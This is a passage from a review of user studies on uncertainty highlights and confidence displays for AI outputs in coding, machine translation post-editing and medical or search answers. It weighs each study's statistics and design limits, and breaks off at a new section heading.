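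Programmers finished significantly faster with the edit model's highlights than with low-probability highlights. They were also faster with the edit model's highlights than with none, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). They were no faster with low-probability highlights than with none. The time limit probably hid part of the difference in speed, because 70% of the programmers ran out of time without highlights or with low-probability ones, compared with 44% with the edit model's. The differences in unit tests passed were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of highlight led to more correct code.

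Programmers would have changed many of the edit model's tokens anyway, so the survival rates in the table should be compared with those for unhighlighted code. Without highlights, 53.5% of the same tokens survived, so highlighting lowered survival by about 18 percentage points. For the improbable tokens, highlighting lowered survival from 76.8% to 73.9%. Programmers mostly disregarded those highlights, and one said "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

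### Why the edit model had an advantage

The edit model drew on people's repairs of the same programs it marked. A real coding tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has repaired yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their version as a best case, and in places it came close to giving away the solution. In the third program, for example, correcting the two highlighted errors was the smallest change that would make the code work. The experiment is good evidence that well-placed highlights save time, but it does not show that anyone can place them well on new code.

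A larger edit model could learn from the records coding assistants already keep of how users change their suggestions. But it would miss mistakes that users don't notice, and it would also learn from changes they make for style. If a bug looks so natural that users leave it in, the model would learn to leave it unmarked.

Highlights also can't mark missing code. The Base 7 program also failed to handle a special case that the unit tests didn't cover, so deleting the "0" was enough to pass every test. Eight of the 30 programmers submitted code that still didn't handle the special case. They were split about evenly among the three conditions, but those with the edit model's highlights submitted sooner, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 without highlights and 9.05 with low-probability ones. Each average covers only two or three people, but several participants said in interviews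 that they had assumed unmarked code was correct, so programmers may come to rely too much on the highlights instead of the code.

When interviewed about other designs, programmers disliked a single score for the whole program, which didn't help them find the error, and nearly all of them rejected exact percentages. Some liked stronger and weaker shading. Many wanted an explanation of what might be wrong, because they couldn't tell from a coloured token whether to delete it, replace it or add something next to it.

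### Highlights on figures in search answers

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) studied people choosing between two SUVs for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length, so each choice depended on four measurements. The study appeared at the CHI conference in 2025, but the researchers ran it in spring 2023.

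Their first experiment, in which 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, showed why a warning might be useful. People with the AI tool took about half as long and were just as accurate on easy comparisons. On a comparison where GPT-3.5 tended to give a wrong cargo space, only 47% of people with the AI tool chose the right car, against 93% of those with the search engine. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

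The second experiment had 120 participants and used GPT-3, because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5. Everyone used the same AI tool, which always gave the same text for the same question. One group saw answers without colour. The second group saw measurements in red if their token probability was 50% or less. The third group also saw measurements above 50% in green. The tool coloured no other words. For a figure like 47.2, it used only the probability of the "47", so the probability of the decimal part didn't affect the colour.

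Accuracy was high in all three groups on the first two comparisons, which were easy. On the third, 26% of the people with plain answers chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both red and green highlights and 53% of those who saw only red ones. Both gains over plain answers were statistically significant. Green highlights may have added a little, but a gap of 5 points between groups of about 40 people could easily be due to chance.

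The gain came from follow-up questions. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at participants who began by asking for the whole comparison in one question. In the group without highlights, only 2 of these 19 participants asked a meaningful follow-up question on either the second or the third comparison, and all 19 were right on the second and wrong on the third. In the two groups with highlights, 5 of 24 followed up on the second comparison, where the first answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 on the third, where it was often wrong. The highlights thus led to more checking mainly where checking was useful. Even so, more than 40% of each highlighted group chose the wrong car on the third comparison.

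The researchers had arranged for the wrong figures to coincide with low confidence. They put the cars' true measurements into a hidden part of the prompt for every question except the first in the third comparison. GPT-3 mostly repeated the true figures with high probability when it had them, but without them it often produced wrong figures with low probability, and the tool coloured those figures red.

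This arrangement helped the highlights in two ways. Red was a much better sign of an error than it would be in an everyday tool, and anyone who asked a second question got an answer based on the true measurements, whereas an ordinary model may well repeat its mistake. The highlights might miss an error like the one in the first experiment, where GPT-3.5 confused the cargo space with the seats up and the cargo space with the seats down. Both are real figures for the right car, so a model could plausibly assign a high probability to the wrong one. The second experiment therefore measured how people respond to a good warning, but not how often token probabilities would provide one.

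### Why the results differed

The experiments differed in size, in which words were highlighted, in how well the highlights matched errors and in how much work a check took. The coding experiment's small sample probably doesn't fully explain why their results differed. Programmers passed 8 percentage points fewer unit tests with low-probability highlights than with none. If we treat each score as pass or fail and ignore that the same people took part in every condition, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from roughly −32 to +16 points. The equivalent interval for the red and green highlights in the search experiment is about +11 to +53. A 10-point benefit could have gone unnoticed in the coding experiment, but probably not one of 32 points, the midpoint of the search interval.

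The best evidence is about the effect of matching highlights to errors, because the coding experiment varied this directly. It compared the edit model's highlights with low-probability highlights on the same programs, using the same group of people, tests and time limit. Both methods highlighted nearly the same number of characters. Only the positions of the highlights differed, and programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights were on the errors. In the search experiment, the hidden prompt ensured that the highlights matched the errors well.

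The choice of which words to colour probably also mattered. When a model splits its probability between 47 and 42 for a car's cargo space, at most one figure is right, as with the conflicting prices in Dentan and colleagues' example. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only measurements, which removed most of the harmless uncertainty about wording before they applied a threshold. Neither experiment isolated this effect. Doing so would require a search tool that colours every improbable word, or a coding tool that colours only numbers and function names.

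The effort of checking is hard to compare between the two experiments. Car buyers could check a red figure by typing one more question, and the answer also gave them the correction. Programmers could learn that the code was wrong with even less effort, because they had unit tests in all three conditions, but locating the error and working out a repair took time. Highlights could help them locate it, but they already knew that the code was failing. Car buyers had no other sign of trouble in the answer, so a red figure gave them new information. This difference may explain a good part of the contrast between the experiments, although neither varied the effort needed for a check.

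A designer could easily miss these differences. Microsoft's *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, a page in the company's library of design examples, recommends highlighting tokens with high edit probabilities, while Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting* presents highlights on low-probability tokens under the same guideline. Both pages warn that measures against overreliance can backfire and that developers should test them with their users. The warning is justified, because copying the second example into a code editor would produce roughly the version that didn't help.

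### How well token probabilities locate faulty code

Codex made mistakes that current models rarely make, such as using keywords from the wrong programming language. Newer models' token probabilities might match their errors better. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) tested this on programs written by GPT-4o and by Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When a program failed its tests, stronger models looked for the smallest patch that made it pass. A line counted as faulty if the patch changed any part of it. This method identifies the faulty lines in each program without asking programmers to repair it.

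They compared token probability with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe resembles the edit model but is practical to use, since it learns from repaired programs and then judges new ones. The probes used activations from a small Qwen model processing the code, so they also worked on code from GPT-4o, whose own activations are not public. The table gives the AUROC for telling faulty lines from sound ones, where 0.5 is chance. The last two columns are for RepoCod, a set of functions from popular GitHub projects, with probes trained only on other test sets.

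| Signal | GPT-4o, all test sets | Qwen, all test sets | GPT-4o, RepoCod | Qwen, RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probe using a 0.5B model | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Probe using a 7B model | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Token probability was only somewhat better than chance for GPT-4o and barely better for Qwen. The probes did much better when they had been trained on similar problems, but most of that advantage disappeared on unfamiliar and more realistic code, where the larger probe was no better than token probability. The original edit model's training was an extreme case of this familiarity, because it was trained on repairs of the same programs. A general edit model therefore probably wouldn't work nearly as well unless its training data included code like the user's.

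Comparing several sampled programs and asking the model to rate each line both did better than token probability. Comparing programs had an AUROC of 0.72 for both GPT-4o and Qwen, while line ratings had 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for Qwen. Both methods need extra calls to the model, which would slow a tool that completes code while someone is typing.

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, asked whether failing programs contain more uncertain tokens than working ones. For four open coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they averaged the probabilities of the least probable tenth of the tokens in each program. On a set of short exercises, CodeLlama's failing programs averaged 0.65 and its working programs 0.70. On another set, OpenCoder's failing programs averaged 0.54 and its working programs 0.55. On harder tasks that involved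 many software libraries, CodeLlama's failing programs had the higher average, 0.73 against 0.60 for working ones. Highlights on the least probable tokens would then be fainter in the failing programs than in the working ones.

Post-training changes these numbers too. In OpenCoder's failing programs, the average token probability rose from 0.87 to 0.92 after instruction tuning, and the average for working programs shifted by a similar amount. A tool with a fixed cut-off like 0.694 would probably colour less of the code after such an update, even though the model's confidence would be no better at separating working programs from failing ones. Developers would have to choose the cut-off again for each new version. The models in this study are small, so the exact figures may not carry over to the leading models.

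### Later coding tools

The closest thing to a repeat of the coding experiment is in *HiLDe* (2025), where Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues tested a code completion tool of the same name, built on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. They first considered highlighting tokens by entropy alone, but entropy was often high for variable names and debugging messages, and the amount of colour overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Entropy was also often low where a model used a popular library function that was wrong for the job.

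HiLDe therefore corrects the entropy for importance. At each position, the tool takes the model's alternative tokens and generates the rest of the line for each one. A second model, GPT-4.1 nano, scores each alternative's importance from 0 to 1 based on whether it would change the program's behaviour. The tool adjusts the alternatives' probabilities by these scores before it computes the entropy. It then strongly highlights a choice between two password-hashing functions but barely highlights one between `total` and `result`. Clicking on a highlight shows the alternatives with short explanations, and if the user picks one, the tool rewrites the code that follows.

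Eighteen programmers, mostly students, each did two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and offered up to five complete alternatives. Their code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a reduction of 31%. With HiLDe, they spent about 76 seconds on each suggestion before accepting it, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant. Every solution written with the ordinary assistant hashed passwords insecurely because that assistant only ever suggested one method, while HiLDe's list of alternatives included better ones.

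This result is more encouraging than the one with Codex, but it is weak evidence about highlights alone, because HiLDe combined better-placed highlights with alternatives and explanations, and no group saw only the highlights. The explanations may well account for most of the benefit, since few of the participants knew much about security. They also gave a reason for the highlight and something to do about it, which the earlier programmers had asked for. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code, so the benefit in everyday programming could be smaller.

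In *From Guessing to Placeholding*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues at Tencent (2026) had the model leave a blank where it would otherwise guess. The developer presses Tab to jump to the blank and fills it in. The researchers' analysis of 3 million interactions suggested that many completions fail in only a few places. In 61% of cases, developers either edited a suggestion after accepting it or rejected it and then typed something very similar.

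Their starting point is the cost rule from the first section in a new setting. Suppose that filling a blank costs the developer *b* and correcting a wrong guess costs *g*. A guess with probability *p* of being right costs (1 − *p*) × *g* on average, so a blank is cheaper when

*p* < 1 − *b* / *g*.

If correcting a wrong guess takes four times as much effort as filling in a blank, the model should leave a blank whenever its best guess has less than a 75% chance of being right. But this rule needs calibrated probabilities, and it failed when the researchers applied it directly. They tried many fixed thresholds for token probability and for entropy on existing Qwen models, but none saved effort overall because misplaced blanks cancelled out the benefit of the useful ones.

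They then trained models on 5,000 earlier suggestions that developers had kept unchanged and 10,000 that developers had edited, with a blank in place of each changed token. This approach is close to the large-scale edit model that Vasconcelos and colleagues had proposed, but it removes doubtful tokens instead of colouring them. In an online comparison over 1.8 million interactions, the average time for reading and editing a suggestion fell from 3.3 to 2.3 seconds, and the number of cursor moves and edits fell by 37%.

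It isn't clear how much of this came from the blanks. In an offline test with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on developers' final code, without any blanks, cut the researchers' measure of editing cost from 60.8 to 39.3. The full method, with blanks, cut it to 36.4, so nearly 90% of the improvement came from learning what developers write. If the ordinary model in the online comparison lacked that training, most of the online improvement could have come from it too. The online test also measured effort, not whether the finished code was correct.

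### Reviewing code that agents write

Most of these experiments involved a few lines of code, which the programmer could read in full. AI agents now produce changes that are far too long to read that way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 69% of about 200 surveyed developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with code written by agents. Reliable highlights would be more useful for these changes than in a ten-minute exercise, because reviewers could use them to decide which parts to read. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) explores this idea with developers, including ways to guide reviewers to parts where the model had low internal confidence. But a reviewer who reads only the highlighted parts will miss every error outside them, so a signal with an AUROC of around 0.6 would be a poor basis for skipping the rest.

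Badly placed highlights also annoy people who didn't ask for them. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports that 48 of the 55 user comments on highlights in a working code review tool were negative, though people with complaints may have been the most likely to comment. Users complained that the tool marked test files, automatically generated code and routine passages instead of the change likely to cause trouble. These highlights came from the attention weights of a model that predicts risky changes, not from token probabilities, but the complaints are very similar to those of the programmers who saw correct keywords highlighted in 2022.

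Where tests exist, running them is usually a better use of effort than acting on a doubtful signal. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) had three small models rewrite their programs whenever an easily computed measure of uncertainty was high. This lowered every model's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, by 3 to 10 percentage points, because the rewriting replaced some correct programs with faulty ones. Rewriting until the program passed its tests raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points, though part of that gain is built in, since passing tests was also the measure of success. The researchers suggest using uncertainty to decide which programs to test, which makes sense when tests are slow or expensive, but a developer whose tests run in a second can test every program.

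## Highlighting likely errors for professional translators

The only way to find the errors in a machine translation is to read it against the original. Many professional translators now do this work, which the industry calls post-editing. If software marked the words that probably need changing, post-editors might work faster or miss fewer errors.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested error highlighting with 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half from English into Dutch. Like the coding experiment, it included highlights based on other people's corrections. These "oracle" highlights give an idea of how much highlighting could help if error detection were far better.

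### The four conditions

The translations came from NLLB 3.3B, a translation model Meta released in 2022. About half the text was social media posts full of slang and abbreviations, and the rest was abstracts of biomedical papers. In the main task, 24 translators each corrected the same 51 documents, which had about 6,800 words in English. Six others had already corrected the texts to provide the oracle highlights, and another twelve later marked the remaining errors.

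After a warm-up task that measured everyone's speed, the researchers randomly assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator per language to each of four conditions:

- no highlights
- highlights from XCOMET-XXL, a model trained on translations in which people had marked the errors
- highlights from NLLB's own uncertainty about the words it had written
- oracle highlights on words that at least two of the three earlier professionals in that language had changed

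Highlights came in two colours, one for minor errors and one for major errors. For the oracle, a major highlight meant that all three professionals had changed the word. The researchers set the thresholds for NLLB's uncertainty to flag about the same share of words as XCOMET, so the colours did not correspond to any particular chance of error. Translators did not know which method had produced the highlights they saw.

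### Uncertainty from repeated runs

The uncertainty signal relies on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network at each step so that it doesn't depend on any one part. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Sarti and colleagues left it on, ran NLLB ten times on each translation, and recorded every token's log probability in each run. The signal for each token is the variance of its ten log probabilities.

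A word with good synonyms might get a probability of 0.4 in all ten runs. Its logprob is always −0.92, so the variance is zero. Another word might get 0.9 in five runs and 0.1 in the other five. Its logprobs are then −0.11 and −2.30, with a variance of 1.2. The second word has the higher average probability, but its probability in each run depends on which parts of the network are active. High variance is meant to indicate missing knowledge, rather than a steady split between several acceptable wordings.

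In a preliminary check, variance predicted the edits made by the earlier professionals much better than raw token probability. The measure was average precision, which summarises the share of flagged words that needed editing across all flagging thresholds. Variance scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, compared with 0.10 and 0.09 for raw probability and 0.16 and 0.19 for XCOMET.

The advantage shrank in a follow-up. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared the signals with six translators' individual edits of the same texts. Variance scored 0.26, raw probability 0.23 and random guessing 0.17. XCOMET scored 0.22 with its default error labels and 0.33 with its probabilities. The highlighting experiment had used the labels, so its trained detector was weaker than it could have been.

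The follow-up also scored each translator's edits as predictions of the other five translators' edits. The average score was only 0.28. Professionals often disagree about which words need changing, so no detector can match all of them.

### Speed

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Those who were fast in the warm-up stayed fast in the main task in every condition, and individual differences affected speed more than the highlights did. Almost all of the few Dutch translators who exceeded 300 characters a minute had either no highlights or oracle ones, which may mean that less accurate highlights slow down the fastest translators.

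At the end, all the translators also corrected a few texts without highlights. Of those who had worked with highlights, two thirds were slower with them than without them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with highlights, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a highlighted medical term makes translators check terminology, while a clumsy phrase in a post is quick to fix. That is plausible, but the final task used different documents, with only 257 words of biomedical text, so some of the difference could come from the texts.

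The paper also states that highlights made the Italian translators significantly faster, but its statistical model of editing time seems to show the opposite. The coefficients for Italian with each kind of highlight are positive, which means more time. More time would also fit the number of changes these translators made.

### Which words translators changed

The table gives the share of characters that translators changed.

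| | No highlights | Uncertainty | Trained detector | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biomedical | 2% | 10% | 12% | 7% |
| Italian, social media | 9% | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Dutch, biomedical | 10% | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Dutch, social media | 19% | 13% | 10% | 12% |

Italian translators who saw highlights changed more than twice as much text as those who didn't, while Dutch translators who saw them changed less. Sarti and colleagues suspect that cultural factors played a part, but three people per condition are too few to tell. The three Dutch translators without highlights changed 7%, 32% and 18% of the characters in the social media posts. Excluding the one who changed 32% would lower this group's average over both kinds of text from 14% to about 9%, no higher than the average for Dutch translators with highlights. The Italian increase is more convincing because all three Italians without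 highlights made few changes.

Translators might change highlighted text because it has a real problem or just because it is highlighted. To separate the two, the researchers compared each set of highlights with the edits of translators who had never seen any. In Italian, these translators were 2.8 times as likely to change text with an uncertainty highlight as other text. The ratio was 3.5 for the trained detector, 6.0 for the oracle and 1.2 for random highlights. The Dutch ratios were lower, at 1.8, 2.3, 2.6 and 1.1 in the same order. The uncertainty, detector and oracle highlights therefore all marked problems that translators would have fixed without them.

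Seeing the highlights also affected where the Dutch translators made their changes. Among those with oracle highlights, the ratio was 4.3 instead of 2.6, although they made fewer changes overall. Even so, translators in both languages left most highlighted text alone, changing between 20% and 37% of the highlighted characters, depending on the language and type of highlight. These figures somewhat understate how often people acted on a highlight, because correcting a word's ending leaves most of its characters unchanged.

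### Errors in the final translations

Professional raters scored a sample of 148 passages from 0 to 100, before and after editing. Editing improved the scores a great deal in every condition. Scores differed little between conditions, though translators without highlights seemed to do slightly worse on social media posts. The raters' error counts differed more between conditions, and the table gives the average number of errors per translator.

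| | Before editing | No highlights | Uncertainty | Trained detector | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, major errors | 55 | 19 | 42 | 28 | 6 |
| Italian, minor errors | 95 | 79 | 77 | 71 | 38 |
| Dutch, major errors | 39 | 24 | 18 | 30 | 32 |
| Dutch, minor errors | 95 | 77 | 66 | 104 | 88 |

In Italian, the oracle group left by far the fewest errors, and the group with uncertainty highlights left more than twice as many major errors as the group without highlights. In Dutch, the uncertainty group did best, and the oracle group left more errors than the group without highlights. It's hard to think of a property of the highlights that would reverse the order between two languages that started with similar numbers of errors. Differences between individual translators are the simpler explanation, so it's risky to conclude much from any single cell, including the impressive 6.

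The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors in the texts, such as swapped numbers, a missing "no" and wrong acronyms. Highlights seemed to help translators correct these. Translators without highlights corrected 44%, compared with 60% for uncertainty highlights, 60% for the trained detector and 63% for the oracle. Each condition had 78 chances to correct an error (13 errors for each of six translators). If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point gain would run from about 0 to 32 points. The real uncertainty is larger because each condition's 78 chances came from only six people.

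Uncertainty highlights covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, while the trained detector marked 62% and the oracle 65%. This result makes the uncertainty signal look better than it is, because NLLB was scoring words that someone else had put into its translation, and such words probably stand out more than a model's own mistakes.

The uncertainty highlights covered every planted error, but they didn't lead to more corrections either. Translators who had them left 40% of the errors in place. Only a third restored the missing "no", compared with half of those without highlights. In another passage, nobody without highlights corrected either of two wrong acronyms, while the oracle group made 58% of the possible corrections, although the oracle highlights covered only one of the two, and only in Dutch. Highlights may make people read the surrounding text more carefully, or the oracle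 group may have included more careful readers.

### What the oracle highlights show

Sarti and colleagues mention an earlier English-to-German translation experiment in which researchers concluded that error detection was still too inaccurate to save translators time. That suggests better detectors might save time, which the oracle condition tests directly by using highlights from professionals who had already corrected the same texts.

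Oracle highlights were only modestly better than automatic ones. They matched translators' edits more closely, but they didn't consistently make translators faster, and they raised the share of planted errors corrected by only 3 points over the automatic methods. Final quality improved substantially in only one language.

In the questionnaire, most translators rated the highlights as fairly accurate but not useful for speed or quality. Oracle and automatic highlights got similar ratings. Several people found them distracting, and one described them as "not quite accurate enough to rely on them as a suggestion". Some ignored the highlights and checked every sentence after noticing unmarked errors. Only one person with oracle highlights said that they made editing faster and easier. Most translators also said that the highlights had not influenced their edits or helped them find errors they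 would otherwise have missed, which doesn't fit well with the editing logs or the results on planted errors. Translators' opinions are therefore a poor measure of whether highlights work, but they do affect whether people will keep using them.

I would not conclude from this that accuracy is unimportant.

The oracle marked words that enough earlier professionals had changed, so it was an imperfect guide to errors. It missed about a third of the planted errors because too few professionals had changed those words, and some of the changes it marked were probably matters of taste. A perfect detector of serious errors might help more. With three translators per condition and language, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit, so it is better evidence against a large, reliable gain than against any gain.

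The researchers used XCOMET to select documents with at least three predicted errors. These texts may have needed more correction than everyday work, and the selection may have favoured the trained detector. The researchers also deliberately left out of the editing tool a glossary, a spellchecker and a store of earlier translations, all of which professionals normally use.

Newer translation models probably make highlighting harder. In the follow-up, Sarti and colleagues also tested the signals on Aya 23, a general language model with 35 billion parameters. Annotators had marked only about 5% of its tokens as errors. Raw token probability had an average precision of 0.08 and entropy 0.10, compared with 0.05 for random guessing, so most highlights would fall on correct words. They couldn't use the dropout method because Aya's layers contain no dropout. XCOMET's probabilities reached about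 0.16, which is still low for a tool that interrupts a professional's reading.

### Highlights for graders and readers

Highlights have worked better for people whose job is to mark errors. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) studied annotators who mark the errors in a translation and then score it. When software marked likely errors beforehand, the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, with no loss of quality and little sign that annotators accepted the software's marks without checking them. Time per error would also fall if the software just led people to mark more errors, so the saving per translation may be smaller. Still, a correct highlight leaves an annotator with less to do, whereas a post-editor still has to find a better wording.

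Readers who must decide whether to use a translation seem to need more than error highlights. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), participants judged whether a Spanish translation was good enough to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback. Error highlights were the only kind that did not significantly improve their decisions. A language model's explanation of the errors and a translation of the Spanish back into English both helped. A table of questions and answers for comparing the original with the translation helped more than highlights or explanations. Highlights and explanations led people to change their minds more often, but also to switch more often from a right decision to a wrong one.

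Explanations might also make highlights more useful to post-editors. *TranslationCorrect* (Wasti, Hung and colleagues, 2025) describes an editing tool that combines predicted errors with detailed explanations from a language model. A user study, based on a standard questionnaire about mental workload, found that the tool made it easier to mark errors. But the tool also brings translation, error prediction and editing into one window, so the study can't separate the benefit of the highlights from the benefit of a more convenient workspace.

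## Showing confidence beside answers to medical and everyday questions

Besides highlighting particular words, an application can show how doubtful the whole answer is, with a percentage, a label such as "low confidence", or an opening phrase like "I'm not sure, but". These displays can change how much people trust an answer, how often they check it, and how often they end up with the right one, but one of these can change without the others. For example, people may trust a system less and still copy its mistakes, or check more often and still miss them.

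Two experiments measured all three, using yes-or-no medical questions that most people can't answer from memory. Each participant answered eight questions. Those with AI help read a prepared answer to each question, and half of these answers were wrong. They could open the links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of wording doubt with 404 people. The researchers took answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and, for one group, replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of half of them with a first-person phrase, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a second group, they used impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw every answer without a hedge, and a fourth worked without AI. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about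 whether the answer was wrong.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang compared levels of detail. Their 192 participants all read the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, in four groups of 48:

- no sign of uncertainty
- words shaded red according to their token probability
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each
- a bar with one percentage for the whole answer

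The shading used token probabilities, while the percentages in the diagram and the bar came from asking the model how uncertain it was. The researchers argue that each level of detail needs its own method in practice, and they checked by hand that the displays didn't obviously contradict each other. This makes the comparison of tools realistic, but a difference between groups could just as well come from the source of the numbers or the graphics as from the level of detail.

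The table gives the estimated averages for each group. Confidence in the AI's answers is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Confidence in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| | "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| | "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| | No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
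| Villavicencio and colleagues | No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 3.58 |
| | Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 3.62 |
| | Diagram of steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.44 |
| | One percentage | 65.7% | 61.7% | 3.50 |

### Accuracy

First-person hedges raised accuracy by a statistically significant 9 percentage points, while the 4-point gain from impersonal hedges was not significant. None of the displays in the second experiment measurably changed accuracy. If we treat each group's 384 answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of shaded words runs from about −8 to +6 points, so we can't rule out a modest gain or loss.

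Randomly placed hedges probably helped because the AI was right only half the time, while people working without it were right 74% of the time. Suppose a reader who sees a hedge always ignores the AI and researches the question alone, with the same 74% success. On those questions, accuracy rises by 24 points if the AI is right 50% of the time, but falls by 16 points if the AI is right 90% of the time. With a more accurate assistant, hedges would have to appear mainly on wrong answers to be useful.

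The same trade-off appears when the results are split by whether the AI was right. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of right final answers from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. Impersonal hedges had larger effects, raising the share from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 95% to 83% when it was right. The first-person group also did well on answers without a hedge, getting about 74% right. This suggests that seeing the phrase a few times made people warier of the whole system, though the 74% figure comes from a separate statistical model and is only roughly comparable with the table.

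Hedges reduced overreliance (accepting the AI's wrong answers), but a lot of it remained. On questions the AI got wrong, people without AI were right 65% of the time, while people who saw the AI's answers without hedges were right only 33% of the time.

Shading words increased people's agreement with the AI, whereas a warning should reduce it. The increase was modest but statistically significant. Agreement rose by about 6 points on both right and wrong answers, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that shading reassures readers, because an answer with a few red words among many plain ones may look mostly certain, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The medical tool also coloured any improbable word, whereas in the car search experiment the researchers had made the colours closely match the errors.

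Participants also trusted the AI more in the first experiment than in the second. When its answers showed no sign of doubt, people agreed with it on 81% of questions in the first experiment and 67% in the second. All the participants in the second experiment had used language models before, and many said they knew that such models make things up. People who are already sceptical are less prone to overreliance, so a warning has less to correct.

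### Checking

The diagram of reasoning steps led people to check less. They clicked on links for 32% of answers, versus 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, versus 34%. Neither the shaded words nor the single percentage had a significant effect on checking. Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram as a check in itself. If so, it is a weak check, because the same model wrote the answer, the arguments and their percentages.

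People with the diagram checked less but were about as accurate, so the extra checking in the other groups may not have helped much. One participant reported checking everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. Yet in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the people without AI, who nearly always searched the web, were the most accurate and the fastest. They took 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 2.1 for those who saw the AI's answers without hedges. Perhaps it is harder to search well with a plausible wrong answer in mind, but neither experiment tested this.

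Hedges mainly increased checking of the answers that contained them. People reported searching the web for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge, compared with 23% of answers without a hedge. They reported basing their decision on the AI's answer 57% of the time when it had a first-person hedge and 73% of the time when it had no hedge. Across all eight questions, the groups shown hedges did not check significantly more than the group shown none.

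People can check answers far less often than they say they do. In the same experiment, participants with AI said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about one third. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources. This gap is a reason for caution about surveys such as *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), in which 96% of 1,000 American chatbot users said they verified answers at least some of the time. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the methods they reported, well below searching online and reading the sources.

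### Trust

First-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers and their willingness to use the system again, which fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a 5-point scale. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on either. In the second medical experiment, none of the displays changed people's confidence in the AI. Two of them lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to 3.96 with the diagram and to 4.09 with the single percentage. Those answers were not measurably worse.

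The largest experiment measured only people's opinions of the chatbot. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one conversation, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble stating the confidence, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing. High and low confidence appeared equally often with right and wrong answers. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

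Before they learned this, people rated high-confidence answers as slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 on a 5-point scale). The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation, and confidence level accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The format had a similarly small effect on trust, with the largest significant difference, between source icons and percentages, at 0.16 standard deviations. People also struggled to recognise errors. They rated wrong answers 3.63 for accuracy on average and right ones 3.78, even though the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

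Once people knew whether the chatbot had been right, the format no longer had a significant effect on trust. Trust was now 1.94 standard deviations higher in chatbots that had answered correctly than in those that had not. This is unsurprising, since people don't need a confidence label to judge an answer when they already know whether it is right. A label could still affect how people treat the next answer, but each participant saw only one answer.

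Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and by 0.41 points after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues therefore recommend cautious indicators, though part of the difference may be because people who saw high confidence started with more trust to lose. Warren and colleagues also suggest that indicators work less well for medical questions, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level in their analysis of perceived accuracy.

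These small effects don't rule out larger effects on behaviour. Participants had no decision to make and nothing to check, so they had little reason to attend to a label.

### What readers take confidence to mean

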